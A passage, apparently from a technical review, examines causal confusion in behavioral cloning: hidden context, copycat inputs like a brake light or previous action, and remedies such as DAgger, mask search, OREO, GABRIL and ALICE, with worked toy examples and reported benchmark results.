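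Swamy and colleagues' results fit the theory, but they average only four runs and cover only simulated robots. The policies with history also used a different type of network, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the input. DAgger also had more data. For HalfCheetah, both methods started with 25 demonstrations, but DAgger added 20 labeled attempts in each of nine rounds. That makes the gap between the two methods hard to interpret, though it doesn't explain why history hurt one and not the other. The reported errors come from the policies' own attempts, so they don't show whether history improved predictions on held-out recordings.

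Vuorio and colleagues gave their policies an unlimited supply of expert demonstrations on HalfCheetah, Ant and a lunar lander whose engine controls were sometimes swapped without the learner's knowledge. Cloned policies with a memory still did much worse than policies trained with the hidden information, while DAgger quickly came close to matching the informed policies on all three tasks. This is good evidence that such clones need more than extra demonstrations. However, they deliberately made the tasks random enough that a learner would be drawn to rely on the expert's actions over other clues, and they didn't test clones without a memory.

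### Early mistakes in a long task

With enough time, a learner might discover the hidden context and make up for a poor start. Swamy and colleagues ask when the learner's average reward per step approaches the expert's as the task gets longer. They assume that the history eventually contains the information the learner needs, and that some policy available to the learner can then act like the expert.

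For DAgger, the remaining gap is at most the error that persists late in the task, multiplied by a constant H. Like u in the earlier bounds, H limits how much harm a single mistake can do. If the late error disappears and H is finite, the gap disappears too, however badly the learner began. The bound for cloning adds up the errors at all steps, so it always includes the early ones.

Swamy and colleagues show with an example that a vanishing error rate isn't enough for a clone to do well. At step t, the clone walks off a cliff with probability 1/(t + 1), and after falling it earns nothing. Its error rate approaches zero, but the chance that it is still on the cliff after 99 steps is one in 100. The example has no hidden context. Even an expert couldn't climb back up, so DAgger's bound isn't useful here either. The favorable result applies to mistakes that the expert could correct, such as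 a wrong pull in the bandit or running too fast for a moment.

The theorem gives a similar guarantee for methods like GAIL, which also let the learner practice, but GAIL's results were mixed in the tests by Vuorio and colleagues. It beat the clone on the lunar lander but did worse on both running robots. It also failed to match the expert in the bandit, because the reward it learns can always be maximized by pulling a single arm, while this expert varies its pulls. De Haan and colleagues' finding that GAIL was unaffected on Hopper therefore doesn't carry over to every task with a hidden cause.

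### The same error as an intervention and as a shift

In causal terms, the clone mistakes its own pull, an intervention, for an observation. The problem can also be described as covariate shift, because the clone meets different situations from the expert. In the bandit, both descriptions involve the same term.

Take a situation to be the correct arm together with the history so far. The probabilities of the feedback are the same whoever is playing, so they cancel when we compare how often the clone and the expert get into a given situation:

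frequency for the clone / frequency for the expert = ∏ π(aᵢ|hᵢ) / π_E(aᵢ|c).

Here hᵢ is the history before step i. The left-hand side is the density ratio that Spencer and colleagues use to measure covariate shift. The denominator on the right is the factor the clone should have left out of its inference.

Suppose arm 1 is correct and the player has pulled arm 3 five times, with negative feedback each time. The expert would make those five pulls with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The clone's probability is about 0.004, because it treats its own pulls as if the expert had chosen them, so each failure makes it more likely to choose arm 3 again. This situation is therefore about 400 times as common for the clone as in the recordings, and the clone's error leads it into situations that its training barely covered.

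Researchers draw the line between this problem and ordinary covariate shift in different places. Swamy and colleagues describe the consequence of missing context as covariate shift, and they class the problem that de Haan and colleagues studied in 2019 as covariate shift without missing information. Vuorio and colleagues, who include de Haan, call the delusion "qualitatively different" from the usual accumulation of errors, which can occur without any hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues make a similar distinction. When nothing is hidden, DAgger's advantage shrinks as the clone gets better at predicting the expert, but hidden information causes a bias that more data or a more powerful network cannot remove.

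### Why the recordings alone are not enough

Leaving out one factor is hard because a trained network learns only the factors' combined effect, and the recordings don't show which arm was correct. Ortega and colleagues explain why letting the clone practice on the recordings fails. If the expert pulled arm 1 and the clone would have pulled arm 3, the recording doesn't contain the feedback for arm 3. Feedback from another recording that begins with arm 3 may not apply, because a different arm may have been correct in that game.

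Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough if the hidden variable stays fixed throughout each demonstration and each demonstration includes every action in every situation infinitely often. One demonstration then shows how the environment responds to each action in that context, separately from how often the expert chose it. Real demonstrations don't come close to this, so the paper's practical method lets the learner act in the environment to collect the missing responses. The method needs no labels from the expert, and it matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third. However, the assumption that the hidden variable never changes is a poor fit for a long drive, where only some stretches of road may be icy.

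*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* proposes a method for learning from fixed recordings under different assumptions. It separates hidden causes that the expert sees from noise that nobody sees, such as wind that disturbs both the vehicle and the recorded action. If the noise adds to the expert's intended action and is independent of noise from far enough in the past, the method can use older history to remove its influence. But the method is designed to estimate the expert's average intended action given the recorded history, which includes the expert's past actions. Without the noise, ordinary cloning learns the same thing, so the method wouldn't stop a clone in the bandit from repeating its first arm.

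## Can experiments reveal which inputs the expert used?

If developers switched the brake light on and off while a human drove, they would see that the light doesn't affect the driver's actions, but they can rarely test every input this way. De Haan and colleagues tried to identify the expert's inputs from recordings alone, but this failed even on MountainCar. They then designed experiments that compare policies with different inputs.

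### Why recordings may not settle it

Causal discovery methods infer a causal graph from recorded data by checking which variables are independent of each other. In the graph of de Haan and colleagues, a nuisance variable correlates with the expert's action A only through the previous step Z, which consists of the previous observation and action. Once we know Z, a nuisance variable X should tell us nothing more about A, while a true cause should. The conditional mutual information measures what X adds:

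I(X;A|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|X,Z).

These are the estimates for MountainCar, in bits.

| Input | Information about the expert's action | Information once we know the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Position (cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Velocity (cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous push (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The last column should separate the causes from the nuisance variable, but all three values are close to zero. The previous push is part of Z, so its true value there is zero and the 0.027 can only be estimation error. The values for the two causes are smaller than that, so the test provides no evidence that the expert used either of them.

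The reason is that MountainCar's physics are deterministic. Anyone who knows the previous position, velocity and push can calculate the present position and velocity. The present values therefore add no information, even though the expert acts on them. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations as one of the known ways a form of this assumption can fail.

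*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) shows how the PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, fails on a chain X → Y → Z when Y is an exact function of X. The algorithm deletes the link between two variables if they are independent given some third variable. It correctly deletes the link between X and Z, because X adds no information about Z once Y is known. But Y also adds no information about Z once X is known, so the algorithm deletes the real link from Y to Z as well. In MountainCar, X would be the previous step, Y the present position and velocity, and Z the expert's next push, so the algorithm would find no causes for the push.

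A fixed destination causes the same problem. A driver uses it, but it never changes during a drive, so the previous step already contains it and the test would reject it as a cause.

Randomness in the world can make the test work. In the brake-light toy model, hazards appear and disappear by chance. With a perfect camera, once we know the previous step, the present hazard still provides 0.12 bits about the expert's action, while the light provides none. Real driving falls between this model and a fully predictable world, since a pedestrian's position in a video frame is nearly, but not exactly, predictable from earlier frames.

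*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) also weakens the faithfulness assumption, requiring mainly that different causal effects don't cancel out. But it covers only linear models, and an expert that chooses among three pushes isn't linear.

In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) skip the independence tests and train a mask over the inputs together with the policy, using only the ordinary imitation loss. They assume that each input is either relevant or irrelevant, and that irrelevant inputs vary in ways that leave the expert's action unchanged. The method suits inputs such as the color of a table or the position of a stray object. It seems a poor fit for the brake light in the toy model with a 95 percent camera, because using the light lowers the loss, so training would favor a mask that keeps it.

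### One network for every set of inputs

De Haan and colleagues represent each guess about the expert's inputs as a mask G, a list with a 1 for each input the policy may use and a 0 for each of the others. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, which soon becomes too many to train a separate network for each as n grows, so they train one network for all of them.

For each recorded example, the program draws a mask at random, with every mask equally likely. It multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, which sets hidden inputs to zero, and passes the result to the network along with the mask. The network needs the mask to distinguish a hidden velocity from a velocity that really is zero. Training then adjusts the network to predict the expert's action, as in ordinary cloning. After training, fixing the mask gives a policy that uses only the inputs that mask leaves visible.

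The next step is to find the best mask, in one of two ways. The first, policy execution, runs the policy with one mask for a whole episode and records the total reward. It repeats this with different masks and looks for inputs whose presence goes with higher rewards. This method needs only the total reward for each episode, not a reward at every step.

The second way is to ask the expert. The program lets the network act with randomly chosen masks and stores the states it reaches. For each state, it calculates how far the action probabilities under the various masks are from their average. It then asks the expert what to do in the states with the most disagreement, and compares the masks by how well their policies match the answers. On an empty road, a policy that relies on the brake light and one that ignores it both predict no braking, so the expert's answer wouldn't help choose between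 them. An answer is much more useful when a pedestrian is in view and the light is off, because the two policies then predict different actions.

Testing every mask would still take too long with many inputs. De Haan and colleagues therefore assume that each input adds a fixed amount to a mask's score:

score(G) = b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ.

For 30 inputs, this replaces more than a billion separate scores with 31 unknown numbers. The program starts with all the weights at zero. After each trial, it fits the weights to the results so far by linear regression and draws the next mask from the updated distribution, which shows input i with probability

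1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)).

The constant τ controls how strongly the program favors inputs with high weights. At the end, the program keeps the inputs with positive weights and hides the rest.

### A case with three inputs

With the previous push included, MountainCar has three inputs and therefore eight masks. Suppose the eight policies earned the following made-up rewards. A reward of −200 means the car never reached the top.

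| Position | Velocity | Previous push | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | hidden | −200 |
| shown | hidden | hidden | −200 |
| hidden | shown | hidden | −120 |
| shown | shown | hidden | −110 |
| hidden | hidden | shown | −200 |
| shown | hidden | shown | −200 |
| hidden | shown | shown | −180 |
| shown | shown | shown | −170 |

With all eight results, an input's weight is the average reward when the policy sees it minus the average when it doesn't. The weight is −187.5 − (−157.5) = −30 for the previous push, +55 for velocity and +5 for position. The program therefore chooses the best mask in the table, which keeps position and velocity and hides the previous push.

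If τ were 30, the next trial would show the velocity with probability 0.86, the position with probability 0.54, and the previous push with probability 0.27.

The score has only four unknown numbers, so four trials could be enough, but the result depends on which four. Trials with no inputs and with each of the three pairs give position a weight of +35, and the program finds the right mask. Trials with each input alone and with all three give position a weight of −25, and the program keeps only the velocity. This mistake arises because the inputs' effects are not additive. In this example, position is worthless without velocity. The mistake lowers the score by only ten points here, and further trials would probably correct it.

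Varying several inputs at once can reveal harmful inputs that removing them one at a time would not. If a car had two brake lights, hiding only one would change nothing, because the clone could use the other. Random masks sometimes hide both, and the reward rises only then, so both lights get negative weights. The last command and the measured velocity were a similar pair of inputs for Lee's cloned drone.

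### What the search found

On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution took only tens of episodes to bring rewards close to those of the ORIGINAL clones, which never saw the previous action. GAIL took about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. De Haan and colleagues found that the final masks kept the true causes and hid the previous action. This version of Hopper has 14 inputs and therefore 16,384 possible masks, and policy execution with the linear score found a correct one after trying only a tiny fraction of them.

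A second version of the search used the recordings to estimate which masks were most plausible and began with those, instead of treating all masks as equally likely. This helped in the first few episodes on MountainCar, but on Hopper it did no better than the simpler version, with either expert queries or policy execution. So the recordings contributed little to the choice of mask, and most of the gain came from the trials.

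For the Atari games, the masks hid numbers in a compressed version of the screen, which had 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Policy execution improved the rewards in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the policies matched clones trained on compressed images without the digit. To see what the Pong mask had hidden, de Haan and colleagues replaced the hidden numbers with random values and turned the result back into an image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable. When they did the same with a random mask that hid as many numbers, the ball and paddles changed too. This is good evidence that the search had found the planted input rather than a mask that happened to score well.

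Expert queries worked less well. On MountainCar and Hopper, a small number of queries closed part of the gap to the ORIGINAL clones and did better than DAgger with the same number. DAgger needed far more labels to match an ORIGINAL clone. The comparison somewhat favors the masks, because a few answers can be enough to choose among existing policies, while DAgger uses its labels to train the policy. But DAgger's labels can also correct mistakes unrelated to a nuisance variable.

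Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. That is plausible, since a policy can have a low average error on recorded driving and still drive poorly, but they didn't test the explanation.

### When one number mixes a cause and a nuisance

A mask can hide the previous push without hiding other information only if the push is a separate input. De Haan and colleagues tested this by rotating the three inputs of MountainCar, so that each new input was a fixed blend of position, velocity and previous push. The rotation loses no information, but hiding a blended input also removes some information about position and velocity, and keeping it leaves the policy some information about the push.

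| Way of comparing masks | Separate inputs | Blended inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy execution, 30 episodes | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries, 20 questions | −140 | −165 |

Blending increased the number of steps needed to reach the top by 8 with policy execution and by 25 with expert queries. The paper gives no spread for these figures, so the 8-step difference could be noise.

Images are harder, because a network has to learn the separation. The Atari experiments compressed images with a β-VAE, a network whose training encourages each number to describe a different aspect of the picture but doesn't guarantee it. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), the paper that introduced OREO, reports results from an independent rebuild of the Atari version, because the code that de Haan and colleagues released covers only MountainCar. At first, policies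 that used the compressed images predicted the expert's actions no better than chance. They improved only after the compression network was also trained to predict actions.

On 27 games with the previous action printed on the screen, the rebuilt method without any trials averaged 71.7 percent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. Plain cloning averaged 73.2 percent. This comparison omits the method's main part, the search for a mask. On six games, the researchers added 100 episodes of running the policy, but performance improved only slightly, which they attribute to the difficulty of separating the contents of an image.

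This is weaker than the original result on three games, though the two aren't directly comparable. The OREO paper used different demonstrations and single frames, and it was testing a competitor to its own method. Its change to the compression network may also have made separation harder, because the digit is useful for predicting actions. Still, the result suggests the method's success on images depends heavily on details of the compression.

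### What the experiments cost

Both kinds of experiment require something that behavioral cloning doesn't. Expert queries require an expert who stays available, and policy execution requires a reward. The reward can be simple, such as whether the car arrived, but someone still has to run the policies.

De Haan and colleagues suggest policy execution for cases like driving, where it may be impossible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a learner would get into. But every mask is equally likely at the start of the search, so half of the first policies would drive with pedestrians masked from their input, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

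These trials also measure how well a policy performs, which doesn't always show which inputs the expert used. In the toy model, the human driver ignores the roadside sign, which shows whether a hazard was present one step earlier, but the clone makes fewer errors when it uses the sign. If the reward counted correct actions, policy execution would keep the sign as an input. So the search finds inputs that a policy can use safely in the trial conditions, which is more useful for building a car than finding the causes of the expert's actions.

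*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither rewards nor expert queries. The expert starts each demonstration from a randomly chosen state. At the first step, an image of a pole's angle depends on that state, but an indicator of the last action can't, because the expert hasn't acted yet. For each input, the method checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input at the first step and to one of the expert's next few actions. If no part is, the method hides the input at every step.

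Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, this procedure almost surely never hides an input that the expert used. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the procedure hid only the number that encoded a colored square planted in the images. The resulting policy did almost as well as one whose images had the square covered by hand. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the procedure clearly beat plain cloning but did worse than covering the indicator by hand, probably because the compression had not fully separated the indicator. The method avoids risky trials, but it requires new demonstrations, control over how they begin, and measurements of the underlying state. A company couldn't apply it to an existing archive of ordinary drives.

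Like the original experiments, both of these tests used an indicator that the researchers had planted. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge validating their method only in synthetic settings and leave realistic ones to future work. Guo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that each known instance of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or the expensive general remedy of asking an expert. They added that no one has shown that any of these remedies transfers to another instance.

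### Searching a robot's image features

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the search to a larger policy. Its method, Causal-ACT, adds a random mask to ACT, a policy that predicts a sequence of actions. In a simulator, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to a second arm. Six other cubes lay in fixed places during the demonstrations, and the researchers removed them for the main test.

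The masks covered the 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers that an ordinary image network produced, with no attempt to separate them. After training, the program compared masks by running the policy in 50 rounds of trials. The reward depended on whether the robot touched the cube, lifted it, attempted to pass it or succeeded. Each success rate below averages three training runs with 50 attempts each.

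| Policy | Successful transfers with the six cubes | Successful transfers without them |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 89% | 23% |
| ACT, demonstrations with varied cubes (best version) | not reported | 91% |
| Causal-ACT | 96% | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | not reported | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, all inputs shown | not reported | 2% |

Chen and colleagues suspect that the 2 percent result comes from both the large amount of irrelevant information and the policy's lack of training with all inputs visible. The second cause is very likely important, so the result doesn't prove that extra inputs do harm. Each training mask showed each feature with probability one half, so the number of visible features almost always stayed within 600 of 76,800. The full set was about twice as large as any the network had received in training. Ordinary ACT, which trained with all its inputs, touched the cube in 87 percent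 of attempts, compared with 10 percent for Causal-ACT with all inputs shown.

The difference between 48 and 82 percent is better evidence, because those policies had the same training and differed only in the mask. The search evidently found a mask that worked better than a random one, but it can't have identified which features were causes, since 50 results don't determine 153,600 weights. Where the trials took place also matters, and the paper doesn't specify this. With the six cubes on the table, even ordinary ACT succeeded 89 percent of the time, so rewards there would do little to favor masks that hid the cubes. If the trials took place without the cubes, the search had access to test conditions that ACT didn't.

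Chen and colleagues also argue that the inputs don't need to be separate, and prove that the expert's action is a well-defined function of its causes even when the inputs influence one another. That is true, but it doesn't help when a single input mixes a cause with a nuisance variable. In the rotated MountainCar, the expert's push is a well-defined function of the three blended inputs. All three count as causes, so the correct mask hides nothing and the clone still receives the previous push.

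The six cubes also differ from a brake light because they never moved during the demonstrations and the robot's actions didn't affect them, so they could hardly help predict what the expert would do. ACT failed because the scene had changed, as Zhao and colleagues' policies did when the table was at a new height. Varying the cubes during the demonstrations worked at least as well as the search here, but the best version relied on scenes that often had only a few cubes and so resembled the test. When every demonstration had six cubes in varying places and colors, the success rate was only 34 percent.

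## What else keeps an extra input from doing harm?

A developer can protect a policy without knowing which inputs the expert used. But someone has to notice the harm, and it can't be detected from held-out loss. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* found that, on Pong with the previous action printed on the screen, accuracy on five held-out demonstrations did not track the policy's game score, so stopping training at the best validation accuracy didn't help.

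### How to check an input

The most direct check is to train the policy with and without the input and run both versions. The difficulty is the number of runs. Suppose one version succeeds 70 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290 runs,

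or 580 in total. With 50 runs each, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five. Large harm is much easier to find, and a drop from 80 to 40 percent takes only about 20 runs each.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, report that robot laboratories usually do only 10 to 60 runs per setting, because people have to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. They warn that adding runs after an inconclusive result and repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. Their own test lets researchers check the result after every pair of runs, up to a maximum chosen in advance, and stop early. It needed up to 32 percent fewer runs than earlier tests of this kind.

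Even 290 runs compare only two trained networks. If the success rates of networks trained the same way vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 10-point effect of the input takes about four networks per version, even if each network's success rate is known exactly. A harmful input can also go undetected when another input carries the same information, as Lee found when the cloned drone copied its measured velocity instead of its last command. If the version with the input does worse, the comparison doesn't show why.

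A check that takes less work is to change only the input in recorded frames and see whether the predicted action changes, as Lee's swaps do. Averaging over all frames would understate the problem in the toy model, because switching the light changes the clone's prediction only when the camera reports a hazard, which is 14 percent of frames. The check can also show only that a policy relies on an input, not that the reliance does harm. The clone that reads the roadside sign drives well, yet it would respond to a switched sign the same way the other clone responds to a switched light. Some swaps also produce combinations of inputs that never occur in the recordings, and a network's output for those may mean little.

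Bansal and colleagues instead changed the true causes. They ran their final policy in 20 simulated situations with and without stop signs, and in 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly in all of them. This is good evidence that the policy responds to stop signs, though a policy can respond to the right cause in simple scenes and still rely on a shortcut in harder ones.

The remaining check measures the error separately on frames where the expert's action changes, as Wen and colleagues did in CARLA. It needs only recordings, but the held-out set has to be large, because 1,000 recorded steps in the toy model contain only about nine first frames of a hazard. In that model, the check would expose the clone with the light. The clone with the roadside sign has the same errors, so this check can't distinguish a dangerous input from a harmless one either. It can also miss a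 failure that begins while the expert's action is steady, such as a robot arm that never leaves its rest position.

Both checks on recordings are cheap enough to apply to every input. The closed-loop runs can then go to the inputs that look suspicious.

### Leaving the input out

The simplest remedy is to remove the input, but that also removes any useful information it carried. In the toy model, removing the brake light is clearly right, but removing the roadside sign would raise the closed-loop error from 1.4 to 5 percent. Removing a robot arm's joint and gripper readings can likewise help or hurt, depending on the task and the cameras.

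Tagor and colleagues tested how the benefit of removing an input changes as the input becomes more misleading, by corrupting their simulated compass at levels from 15 percent upward. The methods that left the compass out faced the same learning problem at every level, and their success rates stayed fairly steady. One of them succeeded in 47 to 59 percent of attempts in the large maze. The success rate of ordinary cloning with the compass fell to zero at 50 percent corruption in the large maze and at 85 percent in the medium one. At 15 percent corruption, methods that used the compass did comparatively well in the medium maze, but in the large maze the best of them succeeded in 21.2 percent of attempts, compared with 51.8 percent for a method that left it out. A slightly misleading input may therefore be worth keeping for a short task but not a long one.

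Removing an input sometimes does almost no harm because the information reaches the robot by another route. Guo and colleagues withheld the base policy's action from their correction module, but the robot still added that action to the module's output. With this design, two hours of human corrections raised success on a real socket-insertion task from 10.0 to 53.3 percent.

### Hiding the input at random

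Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, leaving only its current position, so that the network would have to rely on other cues, such as the stop sign.

The toy model shows when this can work. Suppose half of the training examples hide the light, and a hidden light looks the same as one that is off. When the light really is off, an alarm from the camera occurs in 5.3 percent of steps and is correct in 0.86 percent. When the light is hidden, those figures are 14 and 9.5 percent. The network sees both kinds of frames as the same input, so

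P(hazard | light appears off, camera reports hazard) = (0.0086 + 0.095) / (0.053 + 0.14) ≈ 0.54.

This is just over one half, so the clone brakes. It now misses 5 percent of hazard steps instead of all of them. Hiding the light in fewer than about 42 percent of examples would not be enough.

The result depends on the network being unable to tell a hidden light from one that is off. If it can tell them apart, it can learn a separate rule for when the light is hidden, and it will follow the old, harmful rule whenever the light is visible. In the policy of Bansal and colleagues, a hidden trail looks like the trail of a car that has been standing still, so a network can easily recognize a moving car's visible trail. Random hiding may still help there, because it gives the network more training in recognizing stop signs, but it doesn't make the trail any less predictive.

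All five versions of the policy handled stop signs and red lights well in simulation. All five were trained with the trails hidden, so we can't tell from these results how much the hiding contributed.

De Haan and colleagues tested a form of random hiding by taking the network they had trained with random masks and giving it every input, instead of searching for the best mask. This helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though less than the search did, and among the three Atari games it helped only on UpNDown. But the test was harsher than Bansal and colleagues' method because the network trained on the full set of inputs less often. With 30 inputs, it would get all of them together in about one in a billion training examples, while Bansal and colleagues' network got the past trail in half of its examples. The poor Atari results are therefore weak evidence against hiding a single suspected input.

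### Masking whole objects

If the harmful input is part of an image, the developer may not know which part to hide. OREO, introduced in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, hides whole objects at random while the policy trains, but hides nothing when it plays. A network first learns to compress each image into a grid of codes from a dictionary of 512. Patches that look alike, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. During policy training, OREO selects each code with probability one half and blanks the policy's internal image features wherever a selected code appears. A digit in the image then tends to disappear as a whole, whereas ordinary dropout, which blanks single units, often leaves enough of it to read.

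OREO was tested on 27 Atari games, with and without the previous action printed on the screen. Each policy received a single frame. Scores are averaged over eight training runs and scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 100.

| Method | Without the digit | With the digit | Points lost to the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 82.0 | 73.2 | 8.8 |
| Dropout of single units | 91.5 | 79.0 | 12.5 |
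| Dropout of square blocks | 99.0 | 91.7 | 7.3 |
| Random shifts of the image | 91.7 | 88.1 | 3.6 |
| OREO | 114.9 | 105.6 | 9.3 |

OREO's average gain over cloning was 32.4 points with the digit and 32.9 without it, so it improved the policies but didn't reduce the damage that the digit did. The researchers take the gain without the digit as a sign that the original games also contain misleading inputs. That may be part of the explanation, but hiding parts of an image, as OREO does, could also reduce overfitting. A few games account for much of the average gain, and the median score rose by only about 7 points in either condition.

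On eight of the games with the digit, the researchers also gave the policies four successive frames instead of one. The added history lowered both average scores, the clone's from 70.8 to 62.3 and OREO's from 100.1 to 87.4. OREO kept most of its advantage over the clone.

### Using the expert's gaze

People look at what matters for their next action, so a record of where they look can point the network to the right part of the image. *GABRIL* uses an eye tracker for this. The program turns the gaze points from just before and after each frame into a mask that is bright where the person looked. It then adds a term to the training loss:

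loss = cloning loss + λ × (network's activation map − gaze mask)²,

where the squared difference is averaged over the image. The activation map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest response in the network's last image layer, and λ sets how strongly the map has to resemble the mask. The finished policy doesn't need gaze data.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. The printed digit lowered the plain clone's score in every game, by 30 percent on average, though the size of the drop varied a lot.

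| Game | Cloning without the digit | Cloning with it | GABRIL without the digit | GABRIL with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 9,306 | 5,840 |
| DemonAttack | 734 | 263 | 1,123 | 437 |
| Seaquest | 506 | 406 | 675 | 568 |
| Freeway | 22.4 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 22.8 |

*GABRIL* also compares several remedies on the same 15 games, and the next table gives their average gains over plain cloning. GRIL trains a network to predict the person's gaze along with the action, and GMD uses gaze to select which image features to drop.

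| Method | Gain without the digit | Gain with the digit |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD and GABRIL together | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The methods that use gaze gained more when the digit was present, as expected if gaze steers the network away from it. OREO did not gain more, which fits its results on the 27 games. Still, GABRIL with the digit scored lower than plain cloning without it in 11 of the 15 games, and 13 percent lower on average. Covering up the misleading input works better if the developer knows where it is.

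Gaze has other limits. Drivers sometimes look at the dashboard, so gaze doesn't always rule it out. Gaze also can't show whether to ignore a speed reading that the network receives as a number, because that number isn't in the image. The method also isn't designed for the copycat problem.

### Reweighting the recordings with a simulator

The remedies so far never let the policy act during training. ALICE, the reweighting method of Spencer and colleagues, does so in a simulator. Its simplest version minimizes

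average over the expert's recordings of r(s) × ℓ(π(s), a), where r(s) = d_π(s) / d_E(s).

Here ℓ is the ordinary cloning loss for the expert's action a in state s, and r(s) is the density ratio. Training with new weights changes the policy, and therefore the ratio, so ALICE works in rounds. In each round, it runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the ratio, adds the newly weighted losses to those from earlier rounds, and trains again.

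The toy model shows why the earlier rounds matter. The first clone never turns the light on, so recordings with the light on get a weight of zero. A clone trained only with those weights would learn to brake when the light is off, but nothing would determine what it does once the light comes on.

If the weighted loss is ε and the error in the estimated ratio is γ, Spencer and colleagues prove that

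expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + Tu(ε + γ).

The extra cost then grows in proportion to the task length T, as with DAgger, but without new labels. The recordings still have to cover the situations the policy reaches. Estimated ratios can be very large, so the researchers often raise them to a power between 0 and 1.

No experiment shows that ALICE repairs a harmful input. On the paper's benchmarks, plain cloning already did about as well as the expert, which Spencer and colleagues say "leaves no room for improvement".

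### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger collects labels that the original recordings lack. In those recordings, the same person decides when to brake and controls the light. With DAgger, the clone drives and the expert only labels, so the clone controls the light while the label still depends on the hazard. The data then includes many cases where there is an obstacle and the light is off, each labeled "brake".

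In the toy model, these labeled steps have the same statistics as the frames with a hidden light. If the expert labels as many steps as the original recordings contain, the chance that an alarm is real when the light is off rises to 54 percent, and the retrained clone brakes.

The next round can undo this improvement. The improved clone turns the light on whenever the camera detects a hazard, so a dark light is again evidence that the road was clear a moment ago. With a third batch of the same size, the probability falls to 47 percent and the clone stops braking. A fourth batch brings it back above 50 percent. A real network would probably change less abruptly than this clone, which switches at exactly 50 percent. Ross and colleagues' guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, so a developer has reason not to keep the last one by default.

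Collecting the labels takes a lot of work. For every 1,000 recorded steps, the toy clone needs about 720 labeled steps before it starts to brake, and it drives through roughly 72 hazard steps without braking while the program collects those labels. De Haan and colleagues' hopping robot needed tens of thousands of labels, and human experts find such labeling hard.

Some variants of DAgger let an expert take over when the robot goes wrong, which is easier than labeling every state. Guo and colleagues report that their correction module outperformed one such variant, HG-DAgger, on the socket task. The two methods differ in how they update the policy as well as in their inputs, so the result doesn't show that removing an input works better than asking an expert.

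### Which remedies have worked on an input nobody planted?

Leaving the input out is the remedy with the best evidence. It raised the closed-loop scores of cloned planners that had received past motion or readings of the car's own movement, and it helped the robot policies that had memorized a path. The OREO paper reports that in the unmodified game of Pong, a policy trained on images that included the score display played poorly whether or not the display was visible, while one trained with the display covered played well in both conditions. This failure may be closer to memorizing recordings than to the brake light example, because the score doesn't record the last action.

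Giving more weight to frames where the action changes has also worked when the extra input is ordinary history. In the CARLA experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, it raised the policy with history only to about the level of the policy without it.

OREO and GABRIL both improved driving in CARLA when no misleading input had been deliberately added. With 150 demonstrations, OREO raised success from 43 to 70 percent on routes with one turn and from 17 to 36 percent on longer routes. Ordinary dropout reached 59 and 30 percent on the same routes. *GABRIL* reports improvements in driving score of 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones, based on one trained model per method. Neither experiment identifies an input that had misled the plain behavioral cloning policy, so the gains could come from better use of images in general.

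A policy trained with past motion randomly hidden has driven a real car, but that test included no comparison. The search over candidate causes has worked only on inputs or objects that researchers added, and ALICE has not been shown to work even on those. For DAgger, the closest evidence comes from Swamy and colleagues' experiments with simulated running robots. History is an ordinary input in those experiments, although the researchers deliberately hid the target speed from the policy. Theory supports their result when early mistakes can be corrected.
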